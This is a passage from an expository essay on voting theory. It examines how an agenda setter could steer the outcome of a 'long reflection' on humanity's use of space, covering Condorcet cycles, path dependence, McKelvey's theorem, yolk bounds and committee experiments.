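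Bredereck and colleagues also tested how often control is possible with real preferences, using 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They counted how many of the losing options could have won if the order had been different. In the 108 sets with three or four options, the average was 15.7% under the successive procedure and zero under the amendment procedure. In the 27 sets with more options, it was 8.1% under the successive procedure and 3.5% under the amendment procedure. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that control is usually impossible and that parliaments using the successive procedure should switch to the amendment procedure.

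A losing option can win an amendment vote under some order only if the top cycle has more than one member. The zero for the amendment procedure therefore implies that all 108 of those smaller sets had a Condorcet winner. The successive procedure still allowed some losers to win, so a convener who can choose the procedure as well as the order may have some power even without cycles.

### Other kinds of agenda

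Far-sighted voting limits a convener's power, but how much depends on the kind of agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) reviewed the work of theorists who held that an agenda setter is close to a dictator when people vote sincerely and much weaker when they vote strategically. Those theorists had considered only amendment agendas, but legislatures, and Congress in particular, often use other kinds. When Ordeshook and Schwartz included every type of agenda found in common parliamentary practice, they found that the setter had more influence, even over strategic voters. They also proved some limits to that influence.

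A fourth plan shows how this can happen. Plan D divides space among separate communities as plan B does, but wastes a tenth of it. Every group ranks D immediately below B, and the original cycle over A, B and C remains.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | D | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B | D |

Nobody has a reason to choose D when B is available, but sincere voters can still choose it. If an amendment procedure takes the plans in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, so D wins. Far-sighted voters never choose D under this procedure, whatever the order, because B beats both D and C, and C is the only plan D can beat.

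The successive procedure removes this protection. Suppose the participants vote on the plans in the order D, C, A, B. If D and C both failed, A would beat B. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so they would pass C if D failed. Groups 1 and 2 prefer D to C, so they pass D in the first vote. The participants throw away a tenth of space even though all of them have looked ahead correctly and prefer B to D.

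The convener in this example works with a fixed list of plans. She would have considerably more power over the outcome if she could also add new plans during the voting.

### The flying club

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), the economist Charles Plott and Michael Levine recount trying to use an agenda in this way. They belonged to a large flying club that was going to vote on the size and composition of its fleet, and they had their own preferences about the result.

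A fleet is hard to choose by pairwise votes because there are many possible combinations. Even a club that knew it wanted seven aircraft and had only three models to choose from would have 36 possible fleets. Somebody has to break the choice into smaller questions. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), Levine and Plott observe that groups with many options often narrow them first and then choose among those that remain by a set procedure. The narrowing may be done by a committee, by a chairman, or by the group through common consent. Levine and Plott designed an agenda they expected to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

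One meeting can't show that the agenda determined the outcome, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory experiments with committees, in which they controlled what each member wanted by paying them according to the option the committee chose. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone who controls only the agenda appears able to control the group's decision. They did not know how wide that range was, or exactly which principles the influence depended on.

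The flying club resembles a long reflection more than the three-plan example does, because its members had to choose a combination of features. A plan for space would also have many parts, such as how much to settle, who may go and what to leave alone. But a laboratory committee has fixed preferences and a short meeting, whereas people with years to deliberate could notice where a series of questions was leading and demand a different series.

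### How often cycles occur

If cycles almost never happen, a convener who relies on the amendment procedure has little power over the outcome. Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that the best-known historical examples of cycles do not stand up to scrutiny. Gehrlein (2006), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, surveyed the empirical studies and found that cycles were not widespread, although they had clearly occurred in some real elections. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle among voters' preferences in a poll on who should be Denmark's prime minister.

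*On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed studies covering 265 elections, about 9% of which had a cycle, and judged the paradox's empirical relevance still unsettled. The 9% figure could easily be too high, because researchers may be more inclined to write about elections with cycles.

The largest study so far, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), supports the sceptics. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options in pairs. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but weighting the sample to correct for under-represented groups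 of voters removed the cycle.

They also looked at every set of three options within each election and found a cycle in five of the 8,099 sets (0.06%). If voters ranked options at random, with every ranking equally likely, a large electorate would have a cycle in nearly 9% of such sets.

Barbaro and Kurella explain the difference by noting that most people rate a party lower the further it is from them on the left-right scale, so a party between two others is rarely anyone's last choice. A cycle requires many people to hold particular rankings, and these rankings may be very rare. In the Dutch election of 2017, for example, the three parties that did best in pairwise votes were separated by margins as small as 8 and 15 people in a sample of 938. Reversing both margins would have produced a cycle, but only about 50 people held the one ranking that favours both reversals.

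A long reflection might have fewer cycles than a random vote for the same reason, even if a single scale could not capture its participants' views on the many issues they would have to weigh. Nearly half of the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied needed three underlying dimensions to describe voters' ratings, and a further third needed two, yet cycles were almost absent. Considering several issues does not by itself produce cycles if people's views on them are similar or go together in predictable ways.

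These elections are less informative about dividing resources, where one group's gain is another's loss. Suppose three equal groups care only about their own share of space and must choose among three ways to divide it.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division X | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Division Y | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Division Z | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Groups 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, groups 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and groups 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. No group is in the middle, since each does best under one division and gets nothing under another. If a long reflection turned into a negotiation over shares, cycles could be common even though they are rare among voters choosing a government. If people mainly discussed which future would be best for everyone, the evidence from elections would be a better guide to how common cycles would be.

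Even if there are no cycles, a convener who sets the order of votes keeps some power over the outcome. She can use the successive procedure to defeat a compromise, as she did with plan B, or split one decision into several connected questions.

### Questions that depend on each other

A long reflection would probably begin with narrow questions rather than a vote on complete plans, and build on the answers, as courts and committees do. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) examines what happens when a group decides such questions one at a time. A process is path-dependent if changing the order of the questions can change the result.

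Suppose three judges have to assess three propositions about digital minds:

- p: digital minds can be conscious.
- q: if digital minds can be conscious, humanity owes them a share of the resources of space.
- r: humanity owes them a share.

The judges agree that p and q together imply r, and that there is no other basis for a share. They therefore accept r if they accept both p and q, and deny it otherwise.

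| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because a court can face it when a verdict depends on several separate findings.

Now suppose that earlier decisions bind later ones. In the order p, q, r, the judges accept p and q, each by two votes to one. They then have to accept r, although two of the three reject it. In the order r, p, q, they reject r and accept p, and then have to reject q because accepting it would commit them to r. In the order r, q, p, they reject r, accept q and have to reject p.

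| Order | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r or q, p, r | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r, p, q or p, r, q | Yes | No | No |
| r, q, p or q, r, p | No | Yes | No |

Digital minds get a share only if the judges reach r last. A convener who wants that result can plausibly say that a careful inquiry should establish the premises before drawing a conclusion, while one who opposes it can plausibly say that the group should start with the practical decision. There is no cycle over outcomes, because the only outcomes are a share and no share, and a majority is against a share.

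List proves that if a group treats its members equally, allows them any consistent combination of views and answers every question, then any process in which earlier decisions bind later ones will be path-dependent in some cases. A single person can be path-dependent too, since two valid arguments, each starting from premises the person finds plausible, may lead to opposite conclusions. But this happens only if the person's initial views were inconsistent, while a group can be path-dependent even if every member is perfectly rational.

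Path dependence also gives participants a reason to misreport their views. In the order p, q, r, judge 2 can prevent a share by voting against p, even though she accepts it. The majority then gets the outcome it wants on r, but the group has formally denied that digital minds can be conscious when two of its three members think they can. This would be a serious problem for a long reflection, whose members are supposed to be finding out what they believe.

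One remedy is to let the group reopen earlier decisions. List notes that binding early answers makes most sense when the law requires it, when reversing course is expensive, or when a group would lose credibility by breaking a commitment. A long reflection takes place before any irreversible step, so its participants could usually reconsider their answers. But reopening them would not remove the contradiction between the three majorities. The judges would still have to give up one of their answers, and someone would have to decide which one to reconsider first.

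List considers three further ways to avoid path dependence. One is to let a single person decide, which would defeat the purpose of a collective reflection. Another is to rely on people's views being similar enough for the majority answers to be consistent with each other. Deliberation might make their views similar enough, but a convener couldn't count on it.

The remaining approach is to accept an answer only if it has special support, such as a large majority. In the example, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes is enough to prevent contradictions. If more than two-thirds support each of three answers, fewer than a third reject any one of them, so at least one person must accept all three. Answers that one consistent person accepts can't contradict each other. But some questions may get no answer. Each majority in the example is exactly two-thirds, so the judges would settle nothing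 and the default would apply, which would again give power to whoever chose it.

### Leaving out a question

A convener can also get a conclusion adopted without putting it to a vote. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. He knows that a majority disagrees, so he replaces that proposition with two others, that the economy will grow and that growth would cause inflation, which together imply it.

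Suppose the board has three members. One accepts all three propositions. Another expects no growth and no inflation, but agrees that growth would cause inflation. The third expects growth, but does not expect inflation or think that growth would cause it. Each of the chair's new propositions passes by two votes to one, and together they imply the conclusion that the board would have rejected.

The judges' case has the same structure. The convener could ask them only about p and q, then announce that humanity owes digital minds a share. Dietrich distinguishes this from changing the order of an existing list of propositions. Fixing the order in advance, or drawing it at random, would not stop a convener who can choose which propositions go on the list.

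Dietrich asks whether a better voting rule could prevent such manipulation. He considers two requirements that seem reasonable. The first is that the group's answer to each question depends only on what its members think about that question, so adding or removing other questions can't change it. The second is that the group accepts anything that every member's answers imply, even if nobody asked about it directly. For almost any set of connected questions, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, where the group's answers are always those of one particular person.

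Dietrich's result applies to voting rules that must give a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of views. It means that a long reflection can't rely on a clever voting rule to make the choice of questions harmless. A convener still can't always get the conclusion she wants. If the judges all agreed, for example, neither the order nor the choice of questions would matter under majority voting.

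The order makes no difference in two cases. One is a list of no more than two questions. The other is a list whose propositions form a scale, each implying the next. For example, a convener could ask whether digital minds should get at least 30% of the resources of space, at least 20%, and at least 10%. Anyone who says yes to a higher figure will also say yes to the lower ones, so with an odd number of participants the majority's answers match those of the median participant, whatever the order. Leaving out a figure only makes the answer less precise.

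But a scale like this records how much people would give but not why. Judges 2 and 3 both oppose a share, judge 2 because she rejects q and judge 3 because he rejects p. If researchers later showed that digital minds can be conscious, judge 3 would have to accept r, and a majority would then favor a share. A group that had voted only on the size of the share would not know from its records that it should vote again.

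## McKelvey's theorem and how far it reaches

When participants choose a point on a single scale, such as how much of space to settle, the median participant's ideal beats every alternative, and changing the order of votes in an amendment procedure can't alter that. But a plan for space would have many parts. Even with just two, such as how fast humanity settles space and how much control a common authority has over the settlers, there is usually no plan that beats all the others. In the 1970s the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that in this situation a series of majority votes can lead from almost any plan to almost any other, including plans that everybody likes less than the one they started with.

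An agenda setter who could use this result without restriction could dictate the conclusion of a long reflection. In practice, her power would depend on what she knows, how people vote, which rules she has to follow and how the participants' views are distributed.

### Plans as points

Spatial models extend Romer and Rosenthal's scale to plans with several features. If plans have two features, the options are like places on a map, and each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to her ideal point.

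In a vote between two points, x and y, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them divides the voters. Those whose ideal points lie on x's side are nearer to x and vote for it, while those on the other side vote for y.

A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in every direction. If an option lies to one side of a median line, a majority of voters have their ideal points on the line or beyond it, and all of them gain if the option moves straight to the line. So an option can avoid defeat only if every median line passes through it.

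The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how much symmetry is needed for an option to be unbeatable by majority vote. With five voters, for example, the centre is unbeatable if one voter's ideal point is there and the other four form two pairs, with the members of each pair in exactly opposite directions from her. If one of those four moves slightly to the side, some median line misses the centre, and another option can beat the centre.

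An even number of voters makes stability slightly more likely, because an option can survive on a tie. This makes little difference in a large group. Tovey proves in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* that with an even number of voters in two dimensions, the probability that every option can be beaten rises rapidly towards 1 as their number grows.

### What McKelvey proved

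In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that if voters care only about each option's distance from their preferred point, and no option is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes connects any two points in the space. Even a small departure from symmetry can therefore create cycles that span the whole space, rather than just a few options near the centre.

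The result also holds when people don't measure plans by distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey assumed only that each voter's preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a plan never greatly changes how much she likes it, and that no two voters have matching preferences in any small region. Chains of votes still connect almost any two plans, and they can end at plans that everybody likes less than the starting one. The political scientist Norman Schofield extended the theorem in 1978, and his later work considered paths that move continuously instead of jumping between plans.

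### Four votes away from the centre

Suppose three voters have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle: voter 1 at (0, 2), voter 2 at (−1.73, −1) and voter 3 at (1.73, −1). The coordinates are positions on the two features, measured from a middle plan at (0, 0). The agenda setter starts from this plan, which looks like a fair compromise because it is 2 away from every voter's ideal point.

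She picks two voters and draws the line through their ideal points. A plan on one side of this line is as far from each of the two voters as its mirror image on the other side. A point just short of the mirror image is therefore slightly closer to both of them, so they vote for it, and two votes out of three are enough. She then repeats this with a different pair.

| Winning proposal | Supporters | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 | Distance from the centre |
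|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| (0, −1.95) | 2 and 3 | 3.95 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| (3.38, 0) | 1 and 3 | 3.93 | 5.21 | 1.93 | 3.38 |
| (−3.38, 3.90) | 1 and 2 | 3.88 | 5.17 | 7.08 | 5.16 |
| (−3.38, −5.85) | 2 and 3 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 7.05 | 6.76 |

After four votes the group has a plan about 6.8 from the centre. All three voters are much worse off than at the start and would unanimously return to the original plan if they could. Yet each of them voted for the plan she preferred every time. In each vote, the two supporters gained 0.05 or less, while the third voter lost between 1.95 and 5.15. Everyone was outvoted at least once, and those losses far outweighed the gains.

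The agenda setter can continue in this way for as long as she likes, provided the features have no upper limit. The features of real plans would have limits. Humanity can't settle more than all of space, for example, so she could push the group only to the edge of what is possible.

### What the agenda setter needs

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) examines what such a setter needs. She must know everyone's preferences. In the example, the margins are so thin that a small error about voter 2's ideal point could lose her a vote.

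She also needs people to vote for very small gains. If voters in the example refused any change that brought them less than 0.3 closer to their ideal points, the centre could never lose. The most that two voters can both gain is 0.27, by moving to the point halfway between their ideal points, which is 1.73 from each. People may well refuse such changes if they value stability or notice how much someone else would lose.

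The setter also relies on sincere voting. She can count on it most easily if she reveals one proposal at a time, because voters then can't easily predict where the series will end. This also lets her adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. She needs to be free to write as many new plans as she wants, however different from the existing one, and the starting plan must not come back for a vote at the end.

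Finally, she has to be able to stop the voting. If anyone else could make one more proposal after the fourth vote, they could propose the centre, and it would win. A convener who controls the end date as well as the agenda can close the discussion before that happens.

### How far one vote can move the outcome

Even if the agenda setter has all these advantages, the distribution of views limits how quickly she can move the group away from the centre. The limit depends on the yolk, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is a kind of two-dimensional median, and its radius, r, measures how far the group is from having a Condorcet winner. If r is zero, every median line passes through one point, and that point is the Condorcet winner. In the triangle example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with centre (0, 0) and radius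 1.

Suppose the current plan is at distance d from the centre of the yolk. A new plan can win only if it falls short of the current plan's mirror image across some median line. That line passes within r of the centre, so the centre's mirror image is at most 2r from the centre. Reflection preserves distances, so the current plan's mirror image is d from the centre's mirror image. The new plan can therefore be at most d + 2r from the centre.

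Each further vote adds at most another 2r, so after k votes

distance from the centre ≤ d + 2kr.

With r = 1, four votes can move policy no further than 8 from the centre if it starts there. The agenda setter in the example reached 6.76, most of the way to that limit.

Moving towards the centre is far easier. Feld and colleagues show that when the current plan is more than 2r from the centre of the yolk, the centre beats it in a single vote. An agenda of at most two votes can reach any point closer to the centre than the current plan, whether people vote sincerely or look ahead.

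A small yolk therefore doesn't help much if the default is extreme. Suppose r is 0.1 and the default is 10 away from the centre. A setter needs only one vote to get any plan within 9.8 of the centre, so she can choose almost anything less extreme than the default, much as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The yolk only limits how much more extreme than the default the result can be.

The bound also helps explain why McKelvey's theorem is compatible with the survey evidence that cycles are rare. If one option is more than 2r closer to the centre of the yolk than another, it always wins a vote between the two. So a short list of parties or plans cannot contain a cycle if their distances from the centre all differ by more than 2r. With a small yolk, this could be true of most lists. The long chains in McKelvey's theorem rely on options that someone designs for the purpose.

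### An agenda announced in advance

Suppose the agenda setter has to publish the whole list before voting starts, and the participants know one another's preferences, so they can look ahead. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that the setter can then only obtain an outcome that is uncovered by the default. An option is uncovered by the default if it beats the default, or beats another option that beats the default. Such an outcome is at most two winning steps from the default, however long the list is. Each step adds at most 2r to the distance from the centre of the yolk, so the outcome lies at most d + 4r from that centre.

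This still gives her considerable power. In the triangle, with (0, 0) as the default, she can announce that the group will first choose between the default and (3.38, 0), and that the winner will then face (0, −1.95). The voters can see that the default would lose to (0, −1.95) in the second vote and that (3.38, 0) would beat it, so their first vote is effectively a choice between (3.38, 0) and (0, −1.95).

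Voter 1 dislikes both, but (3.38, 0) is slightly closer to her ideal point than (0, −1.95) is, at a distance of 3.93 rather than 3.95. She joins voter 3 in supporting (3.38, 0), and the default loses even though voters 1 and 2 both much prefer the default to (3.38, 0). Looking ahead keeps the group from reaching a plan 6.8 from the centre, but the group still ends up 3.4 away.

Anglo-American parliaments normally vote on the default last, which limits the agenda setter further. The winner of the earlier votes must then beat the default directly, so it can lie no further than d + 2r from the centre. In the example, voters 1 and 2 would reject (3.38, 0) in favour of the original plan. The setter can do no better than she would with a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the situation Romer and Rosenthal described. On a single scale r is zero, and the bound matches their formula, in which she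 can get a result as far from the median as the default is, but on the other side.

| Procedure | Furthest possible outcome | Limit from the centre with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals revealed one at a time, four votes | d + 8r | 8 |
| Agenda fixed in advance, far-sighted voters | d + 4r | 4 |
| Default voted on last | d + 2r | 2 |

Shepsle and Weingast thought that a setter facing far-sighted voters could usually still get an outcome at or near her ideal point. Feld and colleagues point out that the examples behind this view had only three voters. They expect far-sighted voters to constrain the setter fairly severely in larger groups, where the yolk is usually smaller compared with the spread of opinion.

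### Limiting the size of each change

Requiring every proposal to be close to the current plan would also restrict the agenda setter. In the four-vote example, the group had to jump from one side of the space to the other, and the last two moves were 7.8 and 9.75 units long. The geometry makes such jumps necessary. From a plan 2 units from the centre of a yolk with radius 1, no proposal within 60 degrees of straight outwards can win. At a distance of 10, the blocked angle is 84 degrees on each side, so the setter has to cross to the far side of the centre to go much further out.

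Feld and colleagues calculate the effect of forbidding any change longer than 6 units when the yolk has a radius of 1.

| Current distance from the centre | Furthest distance after one vote | Share of the outward movement possible without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.58 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 54% |
| 7 | 7.81 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.40 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.20 | 10% |

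These figures follow from the same geometry. With a maximum step of s, one vote can add at most 2rs to the square of the distance, which is 12 here. Moving from the centre to a distance of 30 adds 900, so the setter would need at least 75 votes. Without the rule, 15 votes might be enough.

The number of features may also matter. Building on Schofield's work, Feld and colleagues suspect that with two features, a step limit would stop outward movement at some distance, but that with three or more it would not. They did not try to prove this. A plan for space would have many more than two features, so a convention could not assume that small steps would contain its agenda setter, though they would slow her down.

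In a long reflection, a step rule would slow down good changes as well as bad ones. If the group started far from the centre, it would need many votes to get there. Someone would also have to define the distance between two plans, which is much harder for moral questions than for points on a diagram.

### What happens as groups grow

Larger groups tend to have smaller yolks. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) collects results from computer studies that placed voters at random on a 10-by-10 square and measured the yolk. The table below shows these results and what the bounds imply for a setter who starts at the centre of the square, 5 units from the nearest edge.

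| Number of voters | Average radius of the yolk | Furthest outcome with a fixed agenda and far-sighted voters | Fewest votes to reach the edge with sincere voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 2.64 | 4 |
| 75 | 0.44 | 1.76 | 6 |
| 701 to 1,001 | about 0.175 | 0.70 | 15 |
| 2,001 | about 0.10 | 0.40 | 25 |

The figure for 2,001 voters comes from a single simulated group, and the one for 701 to 1,001 voters comes from twenty groups. Miller and Godfrey ran 670 simulations of their own, half of them with voters bunched towards the middle in a bell-shaped pattern. They also found that the yolk shrinks as a group grows beyond about seven members.

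The yolk doesn't always vanish as a group grows, however. In *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, Tovey (2010) proved that the yolk's radius tends to zero as the group grows if its members are drawn at random from a strictly centred population. A population is strictly centred if its own yolk has a radius of zero. In two dimensions, a population is centred if there is a point such that every line through it divides people's ideal points in half.

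Many populations have no such point. Suppose a million people have positions close to each corner of the triangle in the earlier example. Any two of the three groups form a majority, so the median lines still run close to the sides of the triangle, and the yolk still has a radius of about 1. Adding another million people to each corner would not change that radius. Miller and Godfrey note that the positions of real politicians often form clusters, but they leave open how this affects the size of the yolk.

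The choice of participants can therefore affect how much power an agenda setter has, as happened in Israel. In 1996 Israelis began to elect their prime minister directly, with a separate vote for parliament. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) estimates the positions of voters and parties on security and religion before and after this reform, and uses these positions to calculate the uncovered set, a concept from Nicholas Miller. This set contains the options that beat every other option either directly or through one intermediate option, and it always lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk.

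Before the reform, the Labor Party's position was the Condorcet winner in parliament, so parliament's uncovered set was a single point. After the reform, small parties gained ground and the uncovered set became much larger, although voters' positions had barely changed. Bianco and colleagues attribute the change at least partly to the new voting rule. A long reflection could face a similar problem if its convener selected delegates from distinct camps and left out people with views in between.

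### Committees in the laboratory

McKelvey's theorem is about where majority votes could lead, which may be very different from where they usually lead. The political scientist William Riker concluded from it in 1980 that without equilibria "we cannot know much about the future at all," though experiments had already given reason to doubt this.

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked committees of five to choose a point on a plane. They gave each member an ideal point and paid her more the closer the result was to it. When the layout had an unbeaten point, that point predicted the results better than anything else they tested. When there was no such point, the results were still less scattered than theory suggested. Fiorina and Plott wrote that "the pattern of experimental findings does not explode" and wondered whether some undiscovered theory would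 explain it. They also found that committees behaved quite differently when the stakes were much lower, which is a reason for caution about experiments that pay subjects little or nothing.

*A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) proposed the uncovered set as the missing explanation. Voters who look ahead have little reason to promote an option that will probably lose later, so they should concentrate on options that are hard to displace. In the paper's reanalysis of Fiorina and Plott's experiments without an unbeaten point, 12 of the 15 committees had chosen a point inside the uncovered set, and another had come very close.

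They then ran 103 sessions of their own. Each began from a plan that everyone could agree to improve on. A random draw decided who could make the next proposal, and the group could end the session by majority vote. The committees of five could exchange anonymous messages, while groups of 35 could communicate very little or not at all. The chapter by Bianco and Kam reports the results.

| Group and layout | Sessions | Result inside the uncovered set | Inside it or within one grid unit |
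|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, larger uncovered set | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 5 people, smaller uncovered set | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 people, first layout | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 people, second layout | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the uncovered set there took up about 64% of the Pareto set, the area in which no change can benefit everybody. The smaller uncovered set took up only 18% of the Pareto set and still contained 61% of the results, which is better evidence for the theory. In the larger groups, most results fell outside the uncovered set, though often only just. Bianco and colleagues call the overall support "resounding", which seems too strong for the groups of 35. The evidence is much clearer for the weaker claim that groups end up inside the Pareto set. Of the 103 groups, 101 did,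 so almost none settled on a plan when another would have been better for everyone.

Sened, Miller and colleagues report in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* that groups did not necessarily settle on one point. Majorities could still overturn one another's choices, but they mostly did so within or near the uncovered set.

People may also stay near the middle because they care about one another. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann (2021) changed how fairly the options treated committee members while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. This should have made no difference if members were purely self-interested and strategic, but the results strongly favoured concern for others as the explanation. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), he had committees make repeated decisions with two of Fiorina and Plott's layouts. When there was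 an unbeaten point, the groups drifted away from it over time, and its absence had no noticeable effect on their behaviour. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) also found that the existence of an unbeaten point doesn't fully determine what committees choose.

If Sauermann is right, McKelvey's agenda setter would have trouble passing her first proposal in the triangle. It brings two voters only 0.03 closer to their ideal points and takes the third 1.95 further away, so it would fail if those two cared even a little about the third.

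None of these committees had an agenda setter like McKelvey's, though. Participants could propose whatever they liked when their turn came, and no one person controlled the whole series of votes. The experiments are evidence that ordinary majority voting doesn't drift far by itself, but not that a group could resist someone who set out to lead it away from the centre. Plott and Levine's experiments suggest that control of the agenda alone can be very effective.

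A case from the US Senate bears more directly on agenda control but is harder to interpret. In 1974 the Democratic leadership introduced a liberal bill on federal aid for schools during a dispute over racial integration. Successive amendments made it much more conservative. The final version lay inside the estimated uncovered set of the whole Senate but outside that of the Democratic majority. The leadership had written the first draft but could not keep the result where it wanted. Bianco and colleagues had to estimate the senators' positions and choose two dimensions to represent the debate, so they may have misplaced the boundaries of both sets. The leadership also faced open amendment, unlike a convener with sole control of the agenda.

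### Would views about the cosmic future produce a small yolk?

Nobody has measured the yolk for views about what humanity should do with space, so any estimate of its size is conjecture. A world convention could have thousands of members, and if their views formed a single broad cluster, the simulations suggest the yolk would be small. An agenda setter would then need a long and conspicuous series of votes to move the outcome far from the centre.

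But moral views may not form a single cluster. One group might want to create as many happy lives as possible, another might want separate communities to govern themselves, and a third might want to leave nature alone. If views were similar within each group but far apart between groups, and no group had a majority, the yolk would be large no matter how many people took part. A negotiation over shares of space would pose a similar problem.

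People who already favour a compromise could greatly reduce the setter's power. Suppose 28% of participants are close to the centre of the triangle and the other 72% are divided equally among its corners. Any two of the outer groups then have only 48% of the votes, too few to move the plan away from the centre. Every median line passes through the central group, so the yolk shrinks to roughly the size of that group. If deliberation brought just over a quarter of participants to a common middle position, it could therefore remove most of the setter's power over outcomes, even if everyone else still disagreed. But a moral compromise may not exist. Someone who thinks that settling even one planet is absolutely wrong doesn't regard a little settlement as nearly as good as none. Her preferences aren't continuous, so they fit neither the distances in the spatial model nor McKelvey's weaker assumptions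 of 1979.

Even a small yolk might leave the agenda setter with a lot of influence in absolute terms. In the simulation with 2,001 voters, she could still move the outcome by up to 0.4 on a scale of 10, or 4%, under a fixed agenda and far-sighted voting. MacAskill's rough figure of a thousand galaxies for each of ten billion people implies ten trillion galaxies in all. If the scale measured how many of them to settle, a 4% shift would determine whether 400 billion galaxies were settled.

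## Proposals adapted as the process goes on, and the effect of a deadline

When the agenda is fixed in advance and voters are far-sighted, the agenda setter can get no more than two winning steps away from the default. But nobody could publish the whole agenda of a process lasting centuries on its first day. A convener would more likely make one proposal, see how the vote went, and choose the next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this freedom can give her complete control, even if every voter looks ahead perfectly.

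In their model, a single agenda setter without a vote faces an odd number of voters over a known number of rounds. In each round she proposes a plan, and the voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the group carries out whatever wins the last vote. People care only about that final plan, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

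A setter who adapts her proposals as the process goes on can't make binding promises about later ones. This could weaken her, because a published agenda would let her commit to a second proposal that she would rather not make when the time comes. So it was unclear beforehand whether adapting would help her overall.

### Four plans and three voters

Ali and colleagues illustrate their result with four plans. The default is z, the setter's least favourite.

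| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

In pairwise votes, y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. The setter prefers each winner to the plan it beats. But if she gets w, the group has replaced the default, z, with a plan that all three voters like less.

Sincere voters let this happen. The setter publishes the list y, x, w, and each plan beats the one before it.

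Far-sighted voters facing a published list would not let her have w, because w beats only x, and x doesn't beat the default, z. The best she can do is propose x and then y. If x passes the first vote, it will beat y in the second, and if x fails, y will beat z. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x.

Suppose she can adapt her proposals over three rounds. In the last round, she proposes her favourite among the plans that beat the default. She gets y if the default is still z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x.

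With two rounds left and z as the default, the agenda setter proposes y. The voters know that accepting y will lead to x in the last round, while rejecting it will leave z in place and lead to y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so y passes and the final result is x.

With three rounds left, she again begins with y. If it passes, the two remaining rounds are enough for her to get from y to w. If it fails, the two remaining rounds start from z and lead to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y.

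| Current default | Result with one round left | Result with two rounds left | Result with three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

Voters 1 and 3 support all three of the setter's proposals. Voter 1 even votes to replace her favourite plan, z, with her least favourite, y, because otherwise the final outcome would be x instead of w. The setter could also skip the intermediate steps and propose w in the first round, and the same two voters would accept it for the same reason.

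The voters would all be better off if they refused every proposal and kept z. But in the last round voters 2 and 3 would both gain by replacing z with y, so they would break an agreement to keep z unless something bound them to it. Voter 1 can foresee this, so she has no reason to hold out for z.

The table below compares the results, including what happens if the process has no deadline.

| Voters | Proposals | Final plan |
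|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Fixed list | w |
| Far-sighted | Fixed list | x |
| Far-sighted | Adapted, with three or more rounds | w |
| Far-sighted | Adapted, with no deadline | y |

### When the setter gets her favourite plan

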